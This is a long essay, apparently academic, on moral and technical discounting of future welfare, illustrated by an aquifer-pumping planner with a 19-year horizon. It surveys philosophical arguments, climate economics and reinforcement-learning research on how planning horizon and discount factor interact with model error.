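These arguments concern how valuable a person's welfare is, considered impartially. Mogensen observes that we can care more about some people without thinking that others matter less in themselves. He cares more about his wife than about strangers, but doesn't think everyone else should care more about her. Perhaps, for a similar reason, people alive now are permitted to favour their children over their grandchildren, and their grandchildren over later descendants. He calls this *discounting for kinship*.

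Parfit objected that special relationships make no difference when we inflict serious harm. Mogensen replies that they seem to matter a great deal. In the trolley problem, many people think you may divert the trolley towards the one person, but far fewer think so if that person is your child.

Parfit's other objection limits the discount more severely. Kinship adds to the concern we owe everybody, and this extra concern fades as relatives become more distant. The extra concern shouldn't fall below zero, so a remote descendant can never count for less than a stranger alive today. A constant δ of 1.5% would give a descendant 500 years from now 1/1,710 of our weight. To justify this by kinship, we would have to value one of ourselves above 1,710 living strangers. Mogensen accepts that δ must fall over time and suggests that a descendant's weight should never drop below 1/500.

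Another problem is that most future people won't be your descendants. Mogensen answers by considering the present generation as a group. Suppose three people are drowning, two mothers each have a child among them, and the mothers can save only two people by acting together. Together they have most reason to save both children, though neither mother has a special reason to save the other's child. Mogensen suggests that humanity as a whole may similarly have reason to favour the next generation. His argument depends on how a group acquires such reasons from its members, which he leaves open.

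### Closeness in time as a relationship

Lloyd goes further and argues that closeness in time always strengthens some duties, even without kinship. He imagines a woman trapped in a bunker who can disarm only one of two missiles. One will kill 5,000 people in five days, and the other will kill 6,000 in seventy years. Many people he has asked would disarm the first. If duties grow in proportion to the number of lives, this choice requires a δ of only about 0.26% a year. People may also choose this way because they assume seventy years leaves time to evacuate the town the second missile would hit, which would not be pure time preference.

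Lloyd explains why closeness in time might matter by considering the events each person can still influence. The woman in the bunker and the people threatened in five days share nearly all of these events. People seventy years from now can't influence anything that happens before then, so they share fewer with her. Lloyd compares this shared responsibility to friendship or nationality, which many people think create special duties. He also shows that when two people need saving at the same time, distance in space doesn't change the overlap, so his account doesn't require us to neglect people who are far away.

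The geometry is correct, but it doesn't show that overlap creates a duty. Sharing a set of possible influences with a stranger is a much weaker relationship than friendship. Lloyd offers only an initial case and leaves it to critics to show why the relationship is irrelevant. His argument also applies only to people who can have moral duties, so it gives no reason to favor an infant or animal that suffers earlier over one that suffers later.

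Like Mogensen, Lloyd rejects a constant rate. At 1.5% a year, saving one person today would outweigh saving a billion people about 1,400 years from now. Lloyd wants a discount factor that levels off above zero, because we have some duty to save anyone. This can make plans inconsistent, as it can for the machines whose discount isn't geometric. Lloyd replies that duties can change predictably in ordinary life. A man who knew he would be widowed and remarry might have reason to commit money now to his present wife's favourite cause, even though he would later have reason to spend it on his second wife's.

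### Reciprocity, institutions and meaning

The philosopher Joseph Heath also defends a positive rate. In *Climate Ethics* (2017) he argues that a zero rate, taken literally, has absurd or extremely radical implications, and that the standard arguments for it are weaker than philosophers suppose. His wider defence draws on cooperation between generations and how institutions assign responsibility.

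Cooperation can link people who never meet. For example, workers pay for the pensions of the old and expect the next generation to pay for theirs. If duties arise from such arrangements, we might owe more to the generations closest to us. But it would still seem wrong to cause a leak of buried waste that harmed people in 500 years, even if this broke no arrangement between neighbouring generations.

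Institutions divide responsibility because nobody can look after everyone. Parents care for their own children, and governments mainly serve their own citizens. Leaving future people mostly to the care of their own contemporaries could be a similar division of labour. This works for problems that those contemporaries can solve, but they can't refill an aquifer that has collapsed. Even where the division makes sense, it affects who should act, not how bad later suffering is.

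Some economists argue that democratic governments should discount because their voters do. Marginal Revolution's *Why zero temporal discounting within a life is less plausible* (2019) shows why this argument is more convincing for one person than for several generations. Someone who prefers a pleasure sooner at least benefits when that preference is satisfied, but when the present generation prefers its own welfare to that of later people, those later people lose out because of a preference that isn't theirs.

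Riedener rejects pure time preference. He also doubts that kinship can justify enough discounting to stop vast numbers of future people from dominating our decisions, because we owe considerable concern even to unrelated strangers. He looks instead at how caring about future people equally would affect our own lives. He describes a Zen teacher who organises her life around meditation but privately finds it tedious. Her life is inauthentic because she acts on values she doesn't genuinely appreciate. If people in a million years have relationships and arts that we can't imagine, Riedener thinks that acting mainly for those goods would be inauthentic too. It would also give our lives less meaning, because our influence on such people is so indirect.

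Riedener's argument can't support a yearly discount rate, because it concerns people ten thousand or more years away, and people in 100 years will probably lead lives we can largely understand. The argument also seems weaker for pain than for unfamiliar pleasures, since we can appreciate why agony is bad without knowing much else about a person's life. Riedener still thinks we should probably do much more for the far future than we do now.

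### How much a zero rate demands

Many economists favour a positive δ because a δ of zero seems to demand too much of people alive today. Kenneth Arrow calculated that, under plausible assumptions, a δ of zero would require them to save at least two thirds of their income.

A simple model shows where such a figure can come from. Suppose investments always earn a return of R a year. Under the best plan, the last pound invested is only just worthwhile, so R = δ + ηg and consumption grows at (R − δ)/η. If society saves a share s of its income, its wealth and consumption grow at sR. Setting the two growth rates equal gives

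s = (R − δ) / (ηR)

With δ = 0, the share is 1/η, or 67% when η = 1.5. If R = 5%, raising δ to 1.5% reduces the share to 47%. Doubling η to 3 with δ still at zero reduces it to 33%. Partha Dasgupta and others therefore respond to Arrow by questioning his assumption about η. A higher η reduces the sacrifice because the people who would benefit from it are richer than those who would make it.

The objection is more serious than the familiar complaint that utilitarianism requires the rich to give most of their money to the poor, because here the beneficiaries are richer. But we can limit what people have to give up without discounting anyone's welfare. Someone who refuses to give two thirds of her income to strangers needn't believe that their pain matters less than hers. Cowen and Parfit similarly reply that we can treat future welfare as equally valuable without accepting a duty to maximise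 total value. A positive δ is also a clumsy way to limit sacrifice, because it reduces the weight of later harms even when we could prevent them with little sacrifice.

Discounting based on kinship doesn't remove the worry about sacrifice either. Mogensen points out that if the weight given to each later person never falls below 1/500, a large enough future population can still outweigh everyone alive today.

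### Adding up an endless future

As in machine planning, an endless sum of undiscounted welfare may be infinite or have no definite value. Tjalling Koopmans in 1960 and Peter Diamond in 1965 proved that treating all generations alike conflicts with other plausible conditions for ranking endless futures. One is *continuity*, which roughly means that tiny changes in welfare shouldn't cause jumps in the ranking. Lars-Gunnar Svensson showed in 1980 that a complete and impartial ranking is possible without the original continuity condition.

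Others reply that humanity will eventually die out, so the real sum is finite. Dasgupta's more practical reply is that even if the mathematics requires a positive δ, any positive number will do. Greaves gives the example of 10⁻¹⁰⁰% a year, which would have no noticeable effect on any policy. The problem of infinite sums therefore does not support a rate like 1.5%.

### Discounting for outcomes we can't change

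Stern rejected pure time preference and set δ at 0.1% only to account for the yearly risk of human extinction. The 90% weight after 100 years is then the chance that humanity survives that long, as when γ accounts for the risk that a process will end.

Mintz-Woo, in *Principled Utility Discounting Under Risk* (2019), extends this reasoning to what he calls *model-independent outcomes*. An outcome qualifies if its cause lies outside the model and if, once it has happened, its value is the same whichever policy we chose. Let q be the probability that such an outcome has happened by some date, and X its value. If it hasn't happened, let the two policies under comparison be worth U₁ and U₂ at that date. Their expected values then differ by

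[qX + (1 − q)U₁] − [qX + (1 − q)U₂] = (1 − q)(U₁ − U₂)

The value X cancels out, so we can multiply the difference between the policies by 1 − q without deciding how bad extinction would be. If q rises steadily towards 1, this factor looks much like an ordinary discount.

For climate policy, Mintz-Woo uses Stern's figure of 0.1% a year for the risk of extinction. He adds 0.01% for the chance that humanity leaves Earth and another 0.01% for the chance that people on Earth live protected from the climate, such as under domes. The resulting discount rate of 0.12% a year leaves a benefit with 89% of its weight after 100 years. He acknowledges that these probabilities are guesses. His upper figure for extinction risk, 0.42% a year, looks too low for the 50% chance by 2100 that he attaches to it. Starting from 2019, a constant risk would have to be about 0.85% a year to reach 50% by then.

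Broome would prefer analysts to list the possible futures with their probabilities, which would make it clearer that they were discounting for risk. Mintz-Woo agrees that this would be ideal but thinks a discount rate for extinction risk is easier to use, because analysts don't have to put a value on extinction. Like a machine's discount factor, this rate fails when a policy affects the risk itself, as a pandemic prevention programme would. The analyst then has to include extinction in the model and give it a value.

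## Does a planning cut-off amount to a moral discount rate?

Economists who use the Ramsey rule have to pick a value for δ and defend it. An engineer who sets the aquifer machine's horizon at 19 years can avoid the subject, because the program requires only a number of steps. Yet the machine will make the same recommendation whether the district thrives from year 20 onwards or has no water. Someone who thought that welfare after year 19 had no value would make that recommendation too. A critic could conclude that the engineer has in effect chosen a very harsh moral discount rate.

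The critic is right that the recommendations would match, but what follows from that is less clear, because "in effect" could refer to the weights in the calculation, the engineer's reasons or the results for the district.

### The weights in the calculation

The discount rate between one year and the next measures how fast the weights fall. If d(t) is the weight of year t, the rate is

d(t) / d(t + 1) − 1

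With a constant discount factor γ, the annual discount rate is 1/γ − 1 every year, or about 5.3% for γ = 0.95. With a 19-year cut-off, consequences have a weight of 1 up to year 19 and 0 from year 20, so the discount rate is zero until year 19 and then infinite.

No constant discount rate produces the same preferences as the cut-off. The machine prefers 1.01 units in year 19 to 1 unit in year 1, which would require a γ above 0.999. It also prefers 1 unit in year 19 to 1,000 units in year 20, which would require a γ below 0.001. The only exceptions are a horizon of one step, which matches γ = 0, and an endless horizon, which matches γ = 1.

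The critic might instead look for the constant rate that gives the same total weight as the cut-off. The cut-off gives 19 years a weight of 1 each, for a total of 19. A constant discount factor γ gives a total of 1/(1 − γ), so the totals match when γ is 18/19, or about 0.947, which is a rate of 5.6% a year. By the same conversion, the 1.5% that Mogensen gives for Nordhaus matches a cut-off at about 68 years, and Stern's 0.1% matches one at about 1,000 years. But replacing the machine's cut-off with the 5.6% rate reverses its choice.

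| Rule | Weight on years 1–10 | Weight on years 11–60 | Pump freely | Restrict use | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 19-year cut-off | 10 | 9 | 64 | 57 | Pump |
| γ ≈ 0.947 | 7.9 | 10.3 | 38.1 | 54.8 | Restrict |

The choice depends only on whether the first ten years or the next fifty have more weight. The cut-off includes all ten good years and only nine of the bad ones. The constant rate gives somewhat less weight to the good years and puts about 6 units of weight on years 20 to 60, which the cut-off ignores. A constant discount rate would favour pumping only if it reached about 7% a year, more than four times Nordhaus's figure.

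Economists also have formal conditions for a constant discount rate, which a cut-off doesn't meet. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), Koopmans derived constant discounting from two features of a person's preferences. One is *impatience*, a preference for getting the same reward earlier. The machine has none within its horizon, since it scores 5 units in year 1 the same as 5 units in year 19. The other is *stationarity*, which means that a choice between two dated rewards depends on the gap between them and not on their dates. The machine ranks 3 units in year 11 above 2 units in year 10. If both rewards come nine years later, it ranks the 2 units higher, because the 3 units now fall in year 20, beyond the horizon.

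The critic could still make the weaker claim that a cut-off is a pattern of weights, even though it isn't a rate, and this would be correct. Leike uses one definition of a discount function for both cases, and describes an agent with a finite horizon as one that "does not care what happens after time step m". But this pattern would be very hard to defend as a moral view. Mogensen and Lloyd both argue for giving later people less weight, but both want the weight to level off above zero, so neither would support a cut-off that gives someone in year 19 the same weight as us and someone in year 20 none.

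### Four engineers with the same machine

Suppose four engineers each install a machine with a 19-year horizon. Anna has heard that the government will flood the valley for a reservoir in year 20, after which nobody will farm there. Ben thinks the groundwater model is worthless beyond 19 years. Chen's slow computer can calculate only 19 years ahead overnight. Dora thinks that welfare after year 19 doesn't matter.

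Their machines make identical recommendations, but we could tell the engineers apart by changing the circumstances. Anna would lengthen her horizon if the government cancelled the reservoir, Ben if he got a better model, and Chen if he got a faster computer. Dora would keep hers at 19 years in every case, and only an argument about ethics could change her mind, so hers is the only horizon that expresses a pure time preference.

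The vocabulary of machine learning makes this difference easy to miss. Stenseke describes γ as specifying whether an agent "prefers" long-term or short-term rewards. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes an agent with a γ close to one as valuing future rewards more strongly, then recommends discounting partly for its mathematical advantages. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* notes that economists treat the discount factor as a fact about a person's preferences, while machine-learning researchers often treat it as a setting to tune. An engineer who lowers γ to make an algorithm converge has a fifth kind of reason, and would raise γ again if a better algorithm became available.

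Anna's reason may justify some truncation, but it justifies a 19-year cut-off only if she is certain when farming in the district will end. *Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons* (2019) treats a discount function as equivalent to a belief about the risk of the process ending. On that reading, a 19-year cut-off amounts to certainty that the district will survive through year 19 and be gone in year 20. If Anna instead thought there was a 1% chance each year that farming would end, year 20 should keep 83% of its weight.

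It also matters whose lifetime sets the horizon. In *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, Hutter calls the horizon the only significant arbitrariness in his model of an ideal agent, but says that if the agent's lifetime is known, a horizon of that length correctly maximises its expected reward. A pumping controller due for replacement in year 19 has a known lifetime, but the people who drink the water will outlive it.

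Chen's reason is weak for a machine this simple, because any modern computer can work backwards from year 60 almost instantly. His reason would be better for a model with billions of states, but it would still weaken as computers improved. If he kept the horizon at 19 years after learning that the longer calculation now took a minute, he would start to look more like Dora, or at least like someone who didn't care enough to check.

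Ben's reason is the most respectable, but being unsure how large a later loss will be is different from being unsure whether there will be one.

J. Storrs Hall, in *Ethics for Machines*, treats a long planning horizon as essentially a better understanding of the world. This fits Ben, who would look further ahead if he understood more, but not a machine that has an accurate 60-year model and uses only the first 19 years of it. That machine already has the knowledge, so it would need a different instruction.

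### A horizon in the goal or in the method

The engineers could defend themselves by distinguishing a criterion of rightness from a decision procedure. Stenseke points out that the classic utilitarians Bentham, Mill and Sidgwick offered their principle as a standard for judging acts, not as a strict method for choosing them. Anna, Ben and Chen could likewise say that welfare in year 40 counts fully in their criterion and that the 19-year horizon belongs only to their procedure.

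We can make this more exact with a distinction Stenseke takes from the vision scientist David Marr, between the problem a system solves and the algorithm it uses to solve it. Dora's horizon is part of the problem, which is to maximise the district's welfare over the next 19 years. Chen's horizon is part of the algorithm. The problem is then to maximise the district's welfare with no time limit, and an engineer might tackle it with an algorithm that searches 19 years ahead. The same program can fit both descriptions.

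The standard formalism tends to treat every horizon as part of the problem. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* defines a finite-horizon MDP as one in which the task lasts for a fixed number of steps. That definition suits a game that ends after 40 moves. But nothing about the aquifer ends in year 19, so an engineer who models it this way is treating their own choice of cut-off as a fact about groundwater.

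Some consequentialists do put a horizon in the problem. According to Stenseke, consequentialists disagree about how long outcomes matter, with answers ranging from only the immediate results to all eternity. Machine ethicists have more often discussed other disagreements of this kind. *Which consequentialism?* (Shulman, Jonsson and Tarleton, 2009) describes many "free variables" in consequentialism, settings that the theory leaves open and about which people's intuitions conflict. A summary on LessWrong, *moral divergence*, gives as examples how much to value different experiences, what counts as a preference, and whether to add up or average people's utilities. Neither a horizon nor a discount rate is among its examples, so the paper gives little direct support for treating a horizon as just another free variable.

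A designer can't set the planning cut-off independently of the other variables either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy divides classic consequentialism into separate claims, including that the consequences for everyone count. A criterion that stops at year 19 leaves out everyone born later, so whoever adopts it has given up that claim and needs to justify doing so.

Calling the horizon a shortcut avoids that argument, but the shortcut then needs its own justification. Stenseke asks how anyone could justify an approximate answer to a moral problem without saying how far from the best answer is acceptable. He imagines a dilemma in which the best solution is worth 100 and the approximation only 50. The 19-year shortcut does worse, getting −100 where +180 was possible. If an engineer doesn't know how far the shortcut's result is from the best one, it is hard to see how it approximates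 the stated goal.

A procedure can also come to reflect a value that nobody wrote into it. Suppose a council consults residents about a new road by calling landlines, because it already has the numbers. This doesn't show that the council thinks people without landlines matter less. But if it learns that it is missing most of the young tenants and could easily reach them, continuing to call only landlines suggests something about its priorities. We can judge the choice of a procedure by what the person knew and how practical the alternatives were. We can therefore infer little about an engineer's values from the horizon they first set, but more each time they learn what it leaves out and decide to keep it.

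### What the district loses

If the district commits itself to free pumping for 60 years, it gains 7 units more over the first 19 years than it would under restriction. In years 20 to 60, it loses 164 units, whereas restriction would have gained 123, a difference of 287. People in those years are no better off if the machine ignored them because its computer was slow than if it ignored them because Dora thought they didn't matter.

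How much later people lose also depends on how long the decision binds. If the machine used its 19 years as a moving window and replanned every year, it would switch to restriction in year 2, when restriction would lead by 57 to 50. If the aquifer could recover from one year of free pumping, the short horizon would do almost no damage. We therefore can't judge from the 19-year horizon how badly a system treats later people unless we also know how easily someone can reverse its decisions.

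### What a designer owes the people affected

The designer is responsible for the horizon because nobody else can choose it. Gilbert, Dean and colleagues (2022) point out in *Choices, Risks, and Reward Reports* that the designer, not the learning system, sets how far ahead the system plans, often without precedent.

They don't conclude that longer is better. A self-driving car with too short a horizon might brake hard just before every stop sign, wearing out its brakes and making other drivers react defensively. With too long a horizon, it might drive far below the speed limit to save fuel or prepare for a busy junction miles ahead, causing road rage and accidents. The second half of this example is a less convincing case against long horizons, because a car that looked miles ahead and also counted the accidents it provoked would speed up. The fault lies in what the score leaves out, although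 a longer horizon can make such a fault more harmful by giving the machine more ways to act on it.

Designers should at least state the horizon. *Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning* (Gilbert, Lambert and colleagues, 2022) proposes that developers publish a document with each system and keep it up to date. The document would list the planning horizon, the processes the system does and does not take into account, and the people with an interest in the results. It would also explain how more computing power or better data would change the design, which is where Anna, Ben and Chen differ from Dora. A log of changes would show whether the reason for a horizon still applied.

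The form would need precise terms to be useful. In discussing chatbots, Gilbert and colleagues use "time horizon" for the *context window*, the amount of earlier conversation a model can take in. This limits what the model can use from the past and doesn't determine which later consequences count. A clear entry for a planner would give the number of steps, the length of each step, any discount factor and how long each decision remains binding. For a system trained by reinforcement learning, it would also give the length of the training episodes.

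The district can't tell from a stated horizon whether the choice of horizon matters, so the designer should also provide a sensitivity test. The simplest test is to repeat the comparison with other horizons. These must include longer ones, because the aquifer machine's choice reverses only beyond 20 years.

If the model can't go beyond year 19, the designer can still calculate how large the later consequences would have to be to change the answer. Pumping leads by 7 units at the cut-off, and 41 years remain. Restriction is the better course if it beats pumping by an average of more than 7/41, or about 0.17, units a year over that period. The district's hydrologists may be unable to forecast the water table in year 35, but they can probably say whether an empty aquifer would cause a loss of more than 0.17 units a year. Ben could use this test, which makes his ignorance a much weaker excuse.

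A rough terminal value would be enough here too. Any estimate above 7 units for the advantage of ending year 19 with a healthy aquifer produces the right choice. Leaving the terminal value out amounts to estimating that advantage at exactly zero, so a designer who finds it presumptuous to guess at later welfare can't avoid guessing that way. Almost any estimate a hydrologist would make here would be better than zero.

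The Reward Report documents how people can contest a system's decisions, but many of those who lose water in year 40 will be children or not yet born when the district signs the pumping agreement. They can't complain until it is too late to help. Gilbert and colleagues want outside regulators to have the full documentation, including designs the developer considered and rejected, and a regulator could speak for later residents. Disclosure would give the regulator something to check, but Gilbert and colleagues don't show that it would lead anyone to choose a longer horizon.

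### When rules cover what the planner drops

An engineer might reply that we are judging the planner in isolation. Suppose the law forbids anyone to draw the water table below a safe level. Free pumping is then ruled out, so the planner recommends restriction and its 19-year horizon does no harm. The district as a whole has given plenty of weight to year 40, but through a law instead of the planner's score. It would be unfair to conclude from the planner alone that the engineer treats later people as worthless.

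This reply is often correct. It also explains why an engineer can reasonably give a robot arm a horizon of two seconds if a separate system keeps the arm away from people. But someone had to look beyond year 19 to know that the law was necessary and where to set the level, and the planner depends on that evaluation. If the legislature repeals the law, or the engineer sells the machine to a district that has no such law, the same horizon becomes dangerous without any change to the program. An engineer who relies on a safeguard should name it alongside the horizon.

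A limit also tends to become a target. A planner that gives no weight to year 20 has no reason to leave any water above the legal minimum at the end of year 19, so it will use all the water the law allows, even if the legislature set the minimum slightly too low.

Prohibitions help least when benefits arrive late. Suppose the district could build a basin that channels floodwater into the aquifer. It would take 20 units now and return 1 unit a year from year 5. The planner rejects it because it would return only 15 units within 19 years, though it would return 56 within 60. This decision breaks no law and sets off no alarm, because the district forgoes a future gain rather than losing something it already has. A safeguard would have to require the basin to prevent this, and whoever wrote that requirement would already have done the planning that the machine left out.

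## Choosing the horizon from the errors of the machine's model

Ben stopped his machine at 19 years because he thought the groundwater model was worthless after that. Reinforcement learning researchers have studied in detail how far ahead a machine should plan when its model is partly wrong. They find that planning less far ahead can lead to better decisions, even when those decisions are judged by counting later rewards almost fully.

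### How errors grow along a plan

A model can be wrong about rewards or about transitions. If the district's model overstates each year's income by 0.1 units, its total is 1 unit too high over ten years and 6 units over sixty. A wrong transition causes a larger error because every later prediction then starts from the wrong state. *Understanding Rollout Error in Graph World Models* (2026) shows that the error in the total grows in proportion to the horizon when rewards are wrong, and can grow with the square of the horizon when transitions are wrong.

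*Dual-Frontier* (2026) gives a simple example. A process really pays a steady reward R at every step, but the model wrongly includes a small chance ε, at each transition, of entering an absorbing state that pays nothing. Over H steps, the model underestimates the total by about

H(H − 1)/2 · ε · R

Suppose restricted pumping will really earn the district 3 units a year, but the model includes a false 1% chance each year that the wells fail for good.

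| Horizon (years) | True total | Model's total | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 30 | 28.7 | 1.3 |
| 20 | 60 | 54.6 | 5.4 |
| 60 | 180 | 135.9 | 44.1 |

Doubling the horizon from 10 to 20 years makes the shortfall about four times as large.

Errors can also partly cancel. Many learning machines estimate the value of each step from their estimate for the next one, so mistakes in later estimates carry back into earlier ones and accumulate. *Horizon-Scalable Q-Learning* (2026) shows that if these mistakes average zero and are only weakly related to one another, their typical total grows with the square root of the horizon. If they all go in the same direction, the total grows in proportion to the horizon. A discount factor limits this growth without removing it. At γ = 0.995, the accumulated error levels off after about 100 steps.

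A large error doesn't necessarily cause a bad choice. If the model applied the same false risk to free pumping, it would score pumping at −47 and restriction at 136, and so still rank them correctly. Errors lead to bad choices when they favour some plans over others. A planner picks the plan with the highest score, so it tends to pick plans that the model overrates.

This problem gets worse as the number of plans grows. Suppose one plan is really 10 units better than each of the others, and the model's score for each plan has an independent random error with a standard deviation of 10. With one alternative, the planner picks the best plan about 76% of the time, but with nine alternatives, only about 34% of the time.

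### Planning with one discount factor and judging with another

*The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy* (Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues, 2015) separates two discount factors to explain why a shorter horizon can help. The evaluation discount factor, γ_eval, is part of the problem and is used to measure how well a policy has done. The planning discount factor, γ, is a setting the designer can lower.

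Jiang and colleagues analyze a machine that estimates transition probabilities from data, treats the estimates as exact, and finds the best policy for γ. They then value that policy in the true world with γ_eval. The *planning loss* is the gap between its value and that of the best possible policy, at the starting state where the gap is largest.

They also showed that a lower γ leaves the machine fewer policies to choose from. For fixed rewards, these are the policies that would be optimal under some set of transition probabilities. At γ = 0 there is only one, barring ties, because the machine takes the highest immediate reward whatever happens next. Raising γ never removes a policy from this set, and for γ close enough to 1 the set usually contains a large share of all policies. With ten states and two actions, at least 256 of the 1,024 policies can be optimal.

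An example shows why the set never shrinks. Suppose a policy is optimal at γ = 0.9 in some world, and that world is then slowed down so that the state has a 10 in 11 chance of staying the same at each step. A planner with γ = 0.99 ranks all policies in the slowed world exactly as a planner with γ = 0.9 ranks them in the original, so the policy is also optimal at 0.99, under different transition probabilities.

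### The bound on the planning loss

Suppose the machine has observed the result of every action in every state n times, that it knows the rewards, and that no reward is negative. Jiang and colleagues proved that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the planning loss is no more than

(γ_eval − γ) / ((1 − γ_eval)(1 − γ)) · Rmax + 2Rmax / (1 − γ)² · √( ln(2|S||A||Π| / δ) / 2n )

Here Rmax is the largest possible reward, |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions, and |Π| is the number of policies that could be optimal at γ.

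The expression before the plus sign is the *bias*, the loss from planning with the wrong discount factor even if the model is perfect. It falls to zero as γ rises to γ_eval. The rest is the *estimation error*, the loss from planning with an imperfect model, which grows with γ and shrinks as data accumulate. The best γ is therefore often between zero and γ_eval, and it rises with the amount of data.

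The bias is Rmax times the difference between 1/(1 − γ_eval) and 1/(1 − γ). For γ_eval = 0.99 and γ = 0.9, it is (100 − 10) × Rmax, or 90 × Rmax. No policy can earn more than 100 × Rmax, so the bound allows a machine with a perfect model to lose 90% of the maximum possible reward.

The bound is this loose because it treats all the weight the planner leaves out as lost reward, but a lower γ often leads to the same policy. In the aquifer example with γ_eval = 0.99, planning at γ = 0.95 still selects restriction, so the loss is zero. Planning at γ = 0.9 selects pumping and loses 183 units. If we add 4 to every yearly figure so that none is negative, Rmax is 14, and the bound allows losses of 1,120 units at γ = 0.95 and 1,260 units at γ = 0.9.

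A tighter bound has to use more information about the problem. Jiang, Singh and Tewari, in *On Structural Properties of MDPs that Bound Loss Due to Shallow Planning*, looked for features of a problem that limit the loss when the model is accurate. One is how much actions affect what happens next. For example, if a shop's recommendation today has no effect on how later recommendations turn out, the shop loses nothing by planning with γ = 0. Lefebvre and Durand (2024), in *On Shallow Planning Under Partial Observability*, use this feature to tighten the bound on the bias and also apply it to the estimation error.

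The estimation error halves when the machine has four times as much data. It grows with γ mainly through 1/(1 − γ)², which is 100 at γ = 0.9 and 10,000 at γ = 0.99. The number of policies matters much less, because it appears inside a logarithm and a square root. With ten states, two actions and δ = 5%, going from one policy to all 1,024 raises the estimation error by only 43%. So the formula mostly reflects errors that build up over time, although Jiang and colleagues put more emphasis on the number of policies. We can't tell from such a loose bound which of the two does more harm in practice.

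### What happened in the experiments

Jiang and colleagues generated 1,000 random problems with ten states and two actions, and set γ_eval to 0.99. For each problem they created sets of 5, 10, 20 or 50 histories, each ten steps long, in which a machine acted at random. They built a model from each set, planned with values of γ from 0 to 0.99, and measured each plan's loss in the true problem.

The best γ rose with the amount of data but stayed below about 0.65 on average, even with 50 histories. At γ = 0.65, the effective horizon is about three steps, compared with 100 steps at γ_eval. The best γ also rose with more data in almost all of the individual problems.

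The same pattern appeared in a planner that had an accurate simulator but could run it only a limited number of times, so its errors came from sampling too few futures. It sampled 5,000, 20,000 or 100,000 possible futures before acting. An intermediate search depth earned the most reward in each case, and the best depth increased with the number of samples.

A designer can't measure the planning loss directly, because that would require the true model. Jiang and colleagues therefore tried *cross-validation*. They divided the data into three parts, planned with a model built from two of them, and scored the policy on a model built from the third. They rotated the parts and chose the γ with the best average score. At each data size, the resulting policies did nearly as well as those from the best fixed γ for that size. No single γ did well at all sizes. They warn that a small held-out set can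 make a short-sighted policy look better than it is.

### Planner overfitting and other remedies

In machine learning, *overfitting* means fitting accidental features of the data that don't recur. In *Mitigating Planner Overfitting in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Arumugam, Abel and colleagues (2018) call it *planner overfitting* when a plan exploits errors in a model. They repeated the random-problem experiment and again found that intermediate values of γ worked best.

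The experiments also showed that the bound gives little practical guidance. For these small problems, choosing γ by the bound would mean using γ = 0 with fewer than 50,000 observations of each action in each state, and the full γ_eval with more than 900,000. Yet intermediate values already worked best with a few dozen short histories.

A shorter horizon is only one remedy for a poor model. Arumugam and colleagues also had the machine plan as if it would sometimes act at random, which makes it harder to tailor a plan to the model's quirks. The results almost mirrored those for a lower γ. The machine did best when it assumed a lot of random action with little data, and less with more data. Restricting the machine to simpler policies also improved results. The model's errors alone therefore don't force Ben to shorten the horizon, because he could guard against them without giving later years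 less weight.

### What a lower discount factor does to the model

A *regulariser* is a method that reduces overfitting by constraining estimates. Amit, Meir and Ciosek (2020) proved in *Discount Factor as a Regularizer in Reinforcement Learning* that, for several common learning methods, lowering γ has the same effect as keeping γ_eval and adding a penalty on large value estimates. The equivalence requires rescaling the rewards and the size of each learning step.

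In tests on a four-by-four grid, a lower γ helped most when the machine had little data, when the data covered the states evenly, and when the process moved slowly between different parts of the grid. An ordinary penalty on large estimates worked about as well. Unlike the ordinary penalty, the penalty implied by a lower γ is weakest for states the machine has rarely visited and has no effect on states it has never seen.

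Rathnam, Parbhoo and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Discount Regularization*, found a similar problem in machines that plan with an explicit model. Planning with γ = 0.9 instead of 0.99 produces the same policy as keeping 0.99 and changing the model so that, at every step, there is a one in eleven chance that the next state is drawn from a fixed probability distribution, regardless of the present state and action. This change adds the same amount to the value of every action, so that amount can't affect which action is best. Ignoring it leaves the original model with γ = 0.9.

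For the aquifer, this amounts to planning as if each year there were a 9% chance that the water table ended up at a random level, however much the farmers had pumped. A designer who lowered γ to be cautious would be using a model in which overpumping does less lasting damage.

The adjustment is also strongest where the machine has the most data, whereas we would normally want more caution where data are scarce. At these values of γ, it is equivalent to adding one imaginary observation from the lottery for every ten real ones, so an action observed 1,000 times gets 100 imaginary observations and an action observed ten times gets one. In the district's records, normal water levels would have many observations and a nearly empty aquifer very few.

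Rathnam and colleagues found that adding the same number of imaginary observations for every state and action worked better than lowering γ, and they derived a way to set the number separately for each state and action. They note that designers use a reduced or zero γ in mobile health, medicine and education, particularly when data are scarce. Treatments and lessons often have delayed effects, so a short horizon could leave out much of their benefit.

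### Letting the horizon vary

Since the best γ depends on the data, it should change as the machine learns. *POMRL* (Khetarpal, Vernade and colleagues, 2022) studies a machine that faces a series of related tasks with few observations of each, as a planner might when moving between districts with similar geology. The machine starts each new model from the average of the earlier ones. As it completes more tasks, its models improve and it can plan further ahead, even though it gets no more data on each task.

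*Learning to Combat Compounding-Error* (2019) instead sets a separate horizon for each state, based on how much error the model accumulates around it. This sped up learning in its experiments. A planner for the aquifer could then look decades ahead at normal water levels, where it has good data, but it would look ahead the least when the aquifer was nearly empty and a mistake could be permanent.

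Poor observation can also favour a shorter horizon. Lefebvre and Durand generated 10,000 random problems with ten states and grouped the states so that the machine could tell fewer of them apart. The γ it needed to find its best policy tended to fall as the number of distinguishable states fell. When all ten states looked the same, γ = 0 was enough. A machine that can't tell which state it is in has less control over where it goes next, so it gains less from planning.

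In another experiment, agents were trained to balance a pole on a moving cart, with five values of the discount factor γ from 0 to 0.98. With perfect sensors, the highest γ worked best. With moderate sensor noise, a lower γ could do better. With heavy noise, no agent learned the task.

In the random problems, the machine reacted only to its latest observation and had no way to get a better one. In the diagnosis and inspection tasks from *Expected Free Energy as Belief-Dependent Utility for rho-POMDPs*, where agents could give up some reward to get more observations, a low γ removed the benefit of a bonus for gathering information. So a district with few wells might reasonably shorten its horizon when it sets this year's pumping, but the same short horizon could make drilling another well look like a waste of money.

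### Evidence from learned world models

Many recent systems plan with a *world model*, a neural network trained to predict what follows each action. *Double Horizon Model-Based Policy Optimization* (2025) measured the trade-off in one such system between bias and random error in the signal that trains the policy. In all but one of the tasks tested, the bias fell and the random error rose as the model's simulated futures grew from one step to nine.

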